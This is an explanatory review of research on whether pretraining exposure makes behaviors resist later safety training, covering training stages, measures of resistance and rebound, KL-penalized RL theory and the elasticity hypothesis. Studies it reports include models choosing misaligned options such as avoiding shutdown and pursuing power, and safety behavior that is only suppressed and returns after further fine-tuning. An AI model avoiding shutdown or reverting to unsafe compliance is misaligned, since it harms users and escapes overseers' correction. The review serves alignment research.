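# How pretraining exposure affects a behavior's resistance to later safety training

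## Pretraining, safety training and how resistance is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, they train the network on trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. This training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers train the base model on a much smaller set of examples until it answers like a helpful assistant and refuses dangerous requests. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against what developers and users intend.

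Pretraining text contains a lot that nobody wants from the finished assistant, such as insults, stereotypes, instructions for crimes, and stories about computers that deceive their makers. The evidence so far conflicts on whether pretraining on more of this text makes the resulting behavior harder to train away.

### The stages and their sizes

Unlike most AI companies, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, makes its training data public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of the institute's models, and the data for each stage are available. The table shows the stages for one of these models, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

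| Stage | Volume | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | – |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | – |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens | about 90,000 of 2.27 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chat | 3.4 billion tokens | about 110,000 of 2.15 million |
| Direct preference optimization | 260,000 pairs of replies | about 27,000 |
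| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | no safety category |

Midtraining is a short stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected or synthetic documents. In Olmo 3, it includes some instructions with answers, so the data for pretraining and post-training partly overlap.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is still next-token prediction, but on conversations that pair a request with a good reply. The model learns to imitate these replies, which are usually refusals when the request is harmful.

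Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Each update makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. DPO measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, which discourages the model from moving far from that copy.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or another language model. The model is then updated to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

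In the table, everything before post-training comes to about 6.1 trillion tokens and SFT to about 49 billion, a ratio of roughly 125 to 1. If safety conversations are about as long as the average conversation in their dataset, SFT included about 2 billion tokens of safety material, or one for every 3,000 in pretraining. The true amount of safety material is probably lower, because much of the reasoning data consists of long worked solutions in mathematics, which raise the average length. Olmo 3 is not unusual in this imbalance. For SmolLM3, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, a ratio of about 300 to 1.

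Counting updates instead of tokens gives a similar picture. Pretraining changed the parameters of the Olmo model well over a million times. DPO changed them about 2,000 times, with a peak step size 300 times smaller. (By the clock the gap is narrower: for the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9, repeated trials included.)

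The ratio is a reason to worry that early behavior resists change, but none of this shows that it does, and testing it takes an experiment. The same small amount of post-training is enough to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, which is a drastic change.

### Holding safety training fixed

To test the claim, researchers would train several base models that differ only in how much text showing a certain behavior they were trained on. They would then give all the models the same safety training and check whether the behavior is harder to correct in those trained on more of it. If the claim is right, resistance should rise with exposure, but it could also stay flat or fall.

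The models being compared must all receive the same safety training, because safety training has large effects of its own. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and Olmo 3 Think 7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, share a base model, so their pretraining exposure is identical. Yet on the safety evaluation that Ettinger and colleagues ran, Instruct scored 87.6 and Think scored 70.7. Someone comparing finished models from two different companies could not tell a difference like this from an effect of pretraining.

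Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came close to the ideal design. They compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data about AI systems. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes situation and acts as its developers would wish. Both then went through identical SFT and DPO, closely modeled on Olmo 3's. The test used two-choice questions with a tempting misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with them.

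That is a lasting effect of pretraining, but it does not by itself show resistance to safety training. Before post-training, under a simpler prompt, the rates were 45 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the other. The ordinary model's rate fell during post-training but remained higher. Its misaligned behavior may have been harder to remove, or it may have ended higher only because it started higher. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters have to report the starting rate alongside the final one, and preferably test several levels of exposure to see whether there is a trend.

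A second complication in this experiment, which Tice and colleagues point out, is that the safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, while the test questions dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. The result therefore depends partly on how far safety training generalizes from one kind of harm to another. A cleaner test of resistance would aim the safety training at the same behavior it measures.

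### What counts as exposure

About 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 percent of the training tokens. They covered 2,671 scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for each, so the model was trained on the same lesson thousands of times in different words. The documents were spread throughout pretraining and midtraining.

These counts can differ widely. The 5 billion tokens that made up 1 percent of this pretraining run would be less than a tenth of a percent of Olmo 3's. Repetition also makes exposures harder to count. Olmo 3's reasoning data includes about 750,000 mathematics examples from one source, which repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions, leaving roughly 47,000 distinct problems. Ettinger and colleagues then trained on the whole dataset twice. Either 47,000 or 1.5 million would be a defensible count of exposures, so a claim about exposure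 means little unless it comes with a definition of what counts as one.

The same document changes a model by different amounts depending on when it appears in pretraining, because developers usually shrink the size of each update as pretraining goes on. For Olmo 3, the planned final step was a tenth of the largest. When a document appears early, the trillions of tokens that follow can also reinforce or overwrite its effect.

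Exposure in all these senses describes the data. How strongly the model learned a behavior means how probable the behavior is, across many differently worded prompts, before safety training starts. Exposure and learned strength can differ. For example, a base model may have been trained on millions of threats spoken by villains in novels and still assign a low probability to a threat from a helpful assistant. It may also reproduce a fact almost every time when that fact appears in a few hundred documents and nothing contradicts it. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the strength that matters most here, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona, or character.

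The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. Exposure might matter only because it makes a behavior more probable in the base model, and more probable behaviors take more work to correct. A developer could then measure that starting probability directly and ignore the model's pretraining history. The more interesting possibility is that two models with the same starting probability but different histories respond differently to the same safety training.

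### Three measures of resistance

Let *r*(*s*) be the share of test prompts on which a model shows the unwanted behavior after *s* examples of safety training.

The residual rate is *r*(*S*), where *S* is a fixed amount of safety training that every model receives. Of the measures, it takes the least work to obtain, and researchers report it most often. It becomes uninformative close to zero because the counts are so small. With 1,000 test prompts, a rate of 2 percent is 20 replies, and the difference between 15 replies and 25 could easily be chance.

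The correction cost is the smallest *s* at which *r*(*s*) falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5 percent. Measuring it requires testing the model repeatedly during safety training, or training several copies for different lengths of time.

Rebound is the rise in the rate when someone trains the safety-trained model further, either in the opposite direction or on something unrelated. Training on harmless unrelated data is called benign fine-tuning, and it is common because companies adapt released models to their own tasks. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier studies that found such later training can quickly weaken or reverse safety behavior. Olmo 3 may provide a mild example. The safety score of its Instruct 7B model fell from 89.9 to 87.6 during reinforcement learning, whose prompts had no safety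 category.

The three measures can give conflicting results, as this invented example shows. Models A and B have different pretraining data but receive the same 50,000 safety examples. A customer then fine-tunes each model on school mathematics.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests after safety training (residual rate) | 2% | 2% |
| Safety examples needed to get below 5% (correction cost) | 20,000 | 5,000 |
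| Complies with harmful requests after the mathematics | 5% | 40% |
| Rise caused by the mathematics (rebound) | 3 points | 38 points |

On the day of release, both models refuse 98 percent of harmful requests, so a developer who looks only at the residual rate will call them equally safe. Measured by the training needed to correct the behavior, A was more resistant, because it needed four times as much as B. But B is far more resistant by rebound, since its old behavior came back as soon as it was trained on something else. The three measures therefore give different results for the same two models. Feng and colleagues found that real models with equal performance after post-training can also diverge later.

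### Suppression and removal

Model B looks like a case of suppression, a change that stops a behavior from appearing but leaves whatever produces it in the model. Removal would eliminate that source too. Suppression and removal look the same from the outside while the behavior is absent, which is why rebound matters so much in this subject.

The mathematics problems contained no harmful requests, so B is very unlikely to have learned from them how to comply with one, and the tendency was probably there all along. But training on mathematics might make any model more compliant. To rule that out, the experimenter needs a control model that had no exposure to the behavior in pretraining but went through the same safety training and the same mathematics. The control is even more necessary when the later training contains harmful examples, since a model could then learn the behavior from scratch.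 In that case, if the behavior returned noticeably faster than the control first learned it, that would suggest safety training had suppressed the behavior rather than removed it.

A strong rebound in a single properly controlled experiment is good evidence that safety training suppressed the behavior. If the behavior doesn't rebound, that is much weaker evidence that training removed it, because a different dataset or even a cleverly worded prompt might have brought it back.

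A behavior is separate from the knowledge behind it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the knowledge to do so, and the safety training that produced the refusal can leave that knowledge intact. If the model later stops refusing, the knowledge is available at once. In other cases the knowledge should stay, because a model must have learned a stereotype to recognize it in someone else's writing. Tice and colleagues make a similar distinction for text about AI, which can teach a model both facts about misbehaving machines and an expectation of how a machine like itself behaves. An experiment on erasing memorized facts is therefore evidence about changing behavior only if the two processes work alike in the network, which has to be argued separately.

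### Why most of the evidence is indirect

Very few experiments vary exposure during pretraining, apply the same safety training and then measure the outcome. Tice and colleagues describe their 2026 paper as the first controlled study of whether text about AI shapes a model's alignment. Cost is a large part of the reason. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use to price their own work, one model would cost about $40,000 before any post-training. The team could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds, and it did not include reinforcement learning.

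So researchers mostly study related cases. Some fine-tune a behavior into a finished base model, which takes little compute and gives exact control over the number of examples. Some compare models by the total size of their pretraining data, which changes the exposure to everything at once. Others study memorized facts, whose occurrences in the training text they can count. Each approach relies on an assumption, such as that a behavior learned in a few hours of fine-tuning is stored in the network in the same way as one learned from scattered text over several weeks. These assumptions may be sound, but few of these studies test them.

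Direct experiments are becoming cheaper. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute released five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a way to study, on modest hardware, how language models learn. However, even the larger 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues were too weak for tests that involve tools or long tasks, so the team had to ask the models which action they would choose instead of watching what they did.

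## How far reward training can move a behavior from its starting probability

In theory, a formula gives the exact effect of a behavior's starting probability on the outcome of reinforcement learning. It follows from the usual training setup, in which developers reward the model for good answers and penalize it for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the text fluent and varied and discourages odd answers that the grader overrates. It also makes the finished model depend on the starting one.

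### The best policy under a penalty

Take one prompt and all the answers a model could give to it. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before reinforcement learning, *p*(*y*) its probability afterwards, and *R*(*y*) the score that the grader gives it. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy. Training searches for the policy *p* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

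(average of *R*(*y*)) − β × (average of log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)))

Both averages are over answers drawn from the new policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy favors answers that were rare under the old one. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

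The derivation, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives in full, takes a few lines. Raising *p*(*y*) slightly changes the quantity at the rate *R*(*y*) − β(log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + 1). Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever one answer gains, others lose. At the best policy no such transfer helps, which means that this rate is the same for every answer. So log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) equals *R*(*y*)/β plus a constant, and undoing the logarithm gives

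*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to a power, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy is the starting policy with each answer reweighted by its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO by rearranging this formula.

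### Working the numbers

*Z* is hard to compute, but it cancels when one divides the formula for a bad answer by the formula for a good one:

*p*(bad)/*p*(good) = *p*₀(bad)/*p*₀(good) × exp((*R*(bad) − *R*(good))/β)

The left side is the odds of a bad answer against a good one after training. It equals the starting odds times a factor that shrinks as the good answer's reward rises relative to the bad answer's. The table assumes that all good answers get one score and all bad answers get a lower one, and the difference is the reward gap. It shows the gap needed to reduce the probability of the bad behavior to 1 in 10,000, and the probability that remains if every model is trained with the same gap of 9.2β.

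| Starting rate of the bad behavior | Gap needed to reach 1 in 10,000 | Rate left by a gap of 9.2β |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.8β | about 1 in 100 |
| 90% | 11.4β | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 50% | 9.2β | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 7.0β | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1% | 4.6β | about 1 in 1 million |

The starting probability affects the two right-hand columns differently. The needed gap grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds, so a behavior that starts at 50 percent needs twice the gap of one that starts at 1 percent. But for a fixed gap, the remaining odds are proportional to the starting odds, so the first behavior ends with odds 99 times higher than the second. The rate also never reaches zero, because, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, the best penalized policy gives some probability to every answer that had any at the start.

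In the models of Tice and colleagues, the odds of misalignment fell by more than a third for the ordinary model but did not change for the model trained on the extra documents. If the same gap had acted on both, their odds should have shrunk by the same factor. This comparison is only a rough check, because the prompts before and after training differed and part of the training was SFT, which the formula does not cover.

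In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set β to 0.001 or 0.01, so the reward gap was 1,000β or 100β. According to the formula, even the smaller gap would reduce a wrong answer's probability from 50 percent to less than 1 in 10⁴³. The starting probability hardly matters at such settings, so if a penalized behavior survives, the KL penalty is not the reason. The gap is smaller when the grader scores the good answer only slightly higher. When it scores both answers equally, the gap is zero and the starting odds don't change.

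### Frequency in the corpus is a different quantity

The starting probability in the formula is how likely the model is, just before reinforcement learning, to give a certain answer to a particular prompt in the assistant's role. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The formula does not include how often the behavior occurs in the pretraining text.

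The formula also has no term for how much text lies behind a probability. Two models with the same starting policy have the same best policy, whether they learned it from a thousand documents or a billion. (Elasticity, the theory that a larger pretraining dataset pulls a model back more strongly, is a separate claim.)

Zhao and colleagues tested both points, more or less by accident. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematical text and sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. One set, TinyGSM, had 12.3 million problems with solutions in code. Another, OpenMathInstruct1, had 1.8 million problems, repeated four times for 7.2 million exposures. Although TinyGSM made up more of the data, the pretrained model wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and only 28 percent in the TinyGSM format. The team then trained the model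 with reinforcement learning on grade-school problems. Within one pass over them, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, which gave more correct answers.

In a second run, the team repeated OpenMathInstruct1 eight times instead of four. The pretrained model still used about the same mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. But reinforcement learning drove this model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell. So two models with similar starting probabilities but different pretraining exposure moved in opposite directions under the same training. This is a single pair of runs on very small models, and similar averages can hide differences on individual problems, but it is direct evidence that the starting probability may not be enough to predict the result of training.

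It was also an exception, since in most of the team's runs the model settled on whichever format was most accurate at the start. The format also depended on model size. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to settle on solutions in ordinary language, while the small ones, pretrained on the same data, had settled on code.

### When training stops short of the optimum

The formula predicts neither of those outcomes. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a small β, the best policy keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. If both formats produce some correct answers, both should survive. The formula also gives nearly the same result for β = 0.01 as for β = 0.001, but Zhao and colleagues found that only the higher value preserved some solutions in a second format. Real training runs evidently do not end at the optimum.

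Part of the reason is that maximizing reward pushes a model toward a few answers, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model only resists that push. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the reward objective. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, wherever the model started. Many recent training runs have no penalty or a very weak one, so in principle the starting point should not matter. In practice, developers stop training long before the model reaches that policy, which has much the same effect as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance.

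The other reason is sampling. Most reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written, so an answer it never writes receives no reward or penalty. A common method called GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose a model writes eight answers per prompt and a good answer has a probability of 1 percent. About 92 percent of the groups will contain no good answer. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 will contain one.

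If a bad behavior is so dominant that the good alternative almost never appears, reinforcement learning has little to reinforce, and the logarithm in the formula does not solve this problem. Reducing an already rare bad behavior further toward zero is also slow, because it seldom appears during training.

### Imitation and RL's Razor

SFT does not have this limitation, because the dataset supplies the answers. It trains the model toward the distribution of answers in the dataset, and if training runs long enough, that target does not depend on where the model started. Developers usually run SFT first partly because it can make a good answer that was very unlikely probable enough for the model to produce it during reinforcement learning.

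However, SFT can erode a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a chat model with 3 billion parameters three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with on-policy reinforcement learning, using a reward for success and no KL penalty, then tested all of them on unrelated benchmarks. Both methods improved the models to similar scores on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all their old abilities, while those trained with SFT lost much more, most sharply in mathematics.

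The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. It explained 96 percent of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. The size of the parameter change was a much weaker predictor.

To find out why reinforcement learning moves a model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods. A version that never penalizes wrong answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, as long as the model wrote the answers itself. A method that does use wrong answers, but takes them from another model, behaved like SFT. So the decisive factor was training on the model's own output. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning arrives at the fully successful policy closest to the starting one, even with no penalty. This is the "razor" of the title. (The collapse onto one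 format in Zhao's runs is a reminder that a real network need not meet the conditions of the proof.)

But SFT can also stay close to the starting model. In the image experiment, SFT on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network's own outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting depends on how far the training answers are from what the model would already have produced.

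In safety training, reinforcement learning that corrects one behavior should leave most others intact, which preserves useful skills but also unwanted behaviors that the reward does not target. SFT can move a model further, but with more risk to its abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of useful skills, so it is only a guess that unwanted behaviors follow the same law.

### Does reinforcement learning amplify or create?

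If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, pretraining limits what that training can achieve. The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from caught up and overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

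The team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. In another run, success on the training problems at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Some problems that the base model could occasionally solve had become unsolvable in practice, so reinforcement learning can unintentionally make a behavior practically unreachable. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts (*k*) tested.

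In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far reward training can shift a model's choices in chess, where they could check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles, with 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three. In one example, the pretrained model gave about 95 percent of its probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread that probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move, which had been nearly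 absent, the most likely.

On hard puzzles, the opposite pattern also became more common, in which the correct move stayed out of the top three and the wrong move the model had preferred from the start became even more likely. This is the closest result in these experiments to a resistant behavior. The reward never favored the wrong move. Presumably the model seldom or never found the right move on those puzzles, and what it learned on other puzzles made it more confident in its first choice.

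The chess models that were better at predicting human moves at the end of pretraining also played better after reinforcement learning, and this relation grew tighter with more reinforcement learning (the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99). Models with more pretraining also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern. So longer pretraining made these models easier for reward to move, though toward skills that the pretraining text already taught. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) likewise found that, in chess, several measurements taken after supervised fine-tuning predict performance after reinforcement learning.

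The clearest case of reward training producing a new behavior is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They invented a small symbolic language with rules for replacing a string of symbols with a single symbol, and pretrained a model on chains of single replacements. The hard problems could be solved within the length limit only by using shortcuts that combine several replacements into one step. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that never appeared as single steps in its pretraining data.

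A repeat of the test used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. On four levels of problems that needed shortcuts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a solution has ten steps, each with a probability of 10 percent, the whole solution has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, too low to appear in any realistic number of samples. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 90 percent, the whole solution appears in 35 percent of attempts. Training has amplified steps the model could already take, but the solution is new for all practical purposes. A model's failure in 1,024 attempts therefore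 cannot show that it lacked the individual steps. The same arithmetic would apply to a harmful plan with many steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining. Models pretrained on long chains of replacements later developed shortcuts under reinforcement learning. A control model pretrained on just as many replacements, but scattered among other steps, did not develop the shortcuts to the same degree and behaved like a model pretrained on fewer replacements.

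## The theory that larger datasets hold a model in place

The formula for the best penalized policy does not include the amount of text behind a probability. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this amount matters in its own right. They call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return toward its pretraining distribution "elasticity", and they derive it from the sizes of the datasets. If they are right, any later training will undo the effect of a small safety dataset long before it disturbs what the model learned from a huge pretraining dataset.

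### Training as compression

The theory treats a language model as a text compressor. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. Pretraining and SFT both minimize the average of this quantity, called the loss, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it into fewer bits.

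Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree to describe what the model learns. For simplicity, they assume that there are only two tokens, 0 and 1. Each token is a branch from one node to the next, and each complete text is a path from the root to an end point, or leaf. The weight of a leaf is the share of the dataset's texts that end there, and the weight of any other node is the sum of the weights directly below it. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so the theory assumes that a model learns these weights perfectly down to a certain depth and learns nothing below it. This depth increases with model size.

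When a model learns several datasets together, its tree is the average of their trees, weighted by dataset size. Suppose the pretraining data has 1 trillion tokens and the alignment data has 100 million, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. At some node, the reply either complies with a request or refuses it. Refusals make up 10 percent of the pretraining texts at this node and all of the alignment texts. The combined share of refusals is (10,000 × 10% + 1 × 100%)/10,001, or 10.01 percent.

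A dataset's compression rate is the number of bits per token needed to store its texts with the combined tree. Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so Ji and colleagues normalize the rate by subtracting it from log *M*, where *M* is the number of leaves in that dataset's tree. Storing a leaf would take log *M* bits if all *M* leaves were equally likely, so the normalized rate measures how many fewer bits the combined tree needs than that baseline.

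### The elasticity theorem and the spring

The theorem concerns a large dataset *D*₁ (pretraining), a much smaller dataset *D*₂ (alignment), and a still smaller dataset *D*₃ (later fine-tuning). Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, which is 10,000 in the example. Ji and colleagues derive that, as *D*₃ grows, the normalized compression rate for the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

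The proof requires *k* to be very large and *D*₃ tiny compared with *D*₂. It also assumes that the leaf weights of the three datasets are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves carry much of the weight. Ji and colleagues call this distribution the main limitation of their theory.

It follows that the size of a dataset multiplied by the change in its rate comes to roughly the same number for both datasets. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. If someone pulls on the pair, the same force acts on each spring, and the stiffer one stretches less. In their version of the law,

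*F* ∝ |*D*| × Δ*D*(KL)

where |*D*| is the size of a dataset and corresponds to the stiffness of a spring. Δ*D*(KL) is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset, and corresponds to the stretch. Suppose that fine-tuning on another million tokens changes the model's divergence from the pretraining data by 0.00001. Its divergence from the alignment data would then change by about 0.1, which could be enough to alter its behavior noticeably.

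Ji and colleagues draw two predictions from this. The first, which they call resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Their use of the word is narrower than the one that covers residual rate, the amount of training needed for correction, and rebound. The second prediction, rebound, is that an aligned model returns quickly toward its pretraining distribution when trained in the opposite direction, and returns faster the more alignment training it has had.

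### The resistance test

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and trained a base model on them in order. After each part, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and collected its answers to prompts outside the training data. They then trained checkpoint 1 on checkpoint 2's answers (forward) and checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's answers (backward), and compared the training losses. They did the same for the other two pairs.

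The team used three Llama models from Meta and three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions with answers), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (conversations labeled safe or unsafe). The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The table shows four of them, including those with the largest and smallest gaps.

| Model, data and checkpoints | Backward loss | Forward loss |
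|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca, 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca, 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama2-13B, BeaverTails, 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama2-7B, TruthfulQA, 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent direction. But ten of the 27 gaps are smaller than 0.01, including six of the nine on the safety data, and the results have no error ranges.

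Other explanations don't involve pretraining. The loss on a text is the model's divergence from the source of the text plus the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training can remove. If checkpoint 1's answers are more uniform than checkpoint 2's, training on them gives a lower loss whether or not anything pulls the model back. Familiarity could also lower the loss, because checkpoint 2 has already trained on all the data that shaped checkpoint 1, while checkpoint 1 has never trained on the additional data that shaped checkpoint 2. Every comparison is also between two fine-tuned checkpoints, so the experiment shows at most that a model easily returns to a slightly earlier state.

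### The rebound tests

The rebound experiments are closer to what happens when someone fine-tunes a released model. Ji and colleagues first trained base models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies from BeaverTails in the other. Separate models scored the output for sentiment or safety.

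For both Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B, the models with more positive training started with higher scores, fell faster and ended lower than the models with less. The scores leveled off after the steep initial fall. A higher start could explain the faster fall, but not the lower end point.

Two further comparisons concern the cause. Among Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same happened with more pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared the checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and in an appendix those at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. The TinyLlama comparison is the main evidence that the volume of pretraining data matters.

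Other checks in the appendix used only the film reviews. Rebound also appeared when the negative stage used DPO instead of SFT, when the model was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and when the team trained on unfavorable reviews first. So in these tests, the behavior added by the first round of fine-tuning was easy to undo, whether it was wanted or unwanted.

### Problems with the argument

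The theorem describes a model that learns all its datasets at once. In the refusal example, such a model would refuse 10.01 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, so alignment training would have almost no effect. In practice, developers train on the alignment data last, and chat models then refuse most harmful requests despite similarly lopsided ratios. The theorem does not include the order of training, which clearly has a large effect.

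The size of the pretraining dataset can't hold a model in place in branches of the tree where that data has almost no weight. Alignment conversations would occupy such branches if, as a defender of the theory could argue, their format keeps them separate from web text and the two don't compete.

The theorem also sets only the ratio between the two changes, not their absolute size. According to the expressions in the proof, each additional token of fine-tuning affects the alignment data less when there is more pretraining data, because the new token is a smaller share of a larger total. Going from 2 to 3 trillion pretraining tokens should therefore slow the loss of alignment by about a third. In the experiment, the TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining lost it faster. (The direction of the change is unclear as well. By the printed formula, a higher normalized rate means better compression,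 but the accompanying text describes a lower one as better.)

The experiments also don't vary exposure to a particular behavior. Between 2 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, the number of insults TinyLlama had trained on grew by half, as did the number of apologies. In the spring law, too, |*D*| is the size of the whole dataset. One could apply the law to a single behavior by counting only the documents that show it, but Ji and colleagues neither prove nor test that extension.

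Later researchers have nevertheless built on the theory. Tice and colleagues cite it as a reason that tendencies learned early may be hard to overwrite. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies it to individual training examples, on the view that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions do the most to make the model revert.

### Rebound without dataset size

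In the most detailed reply, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) reproduce the rebound but explain it differently. They trained newer base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, first on safe responses and then on unsafe ones, with three random seeds. Safety fell rapidly back to its starting level no matter how long the models had been trained on safe responses, whereas Ji and colleagues had reported a stronger rebound after more alignment training.

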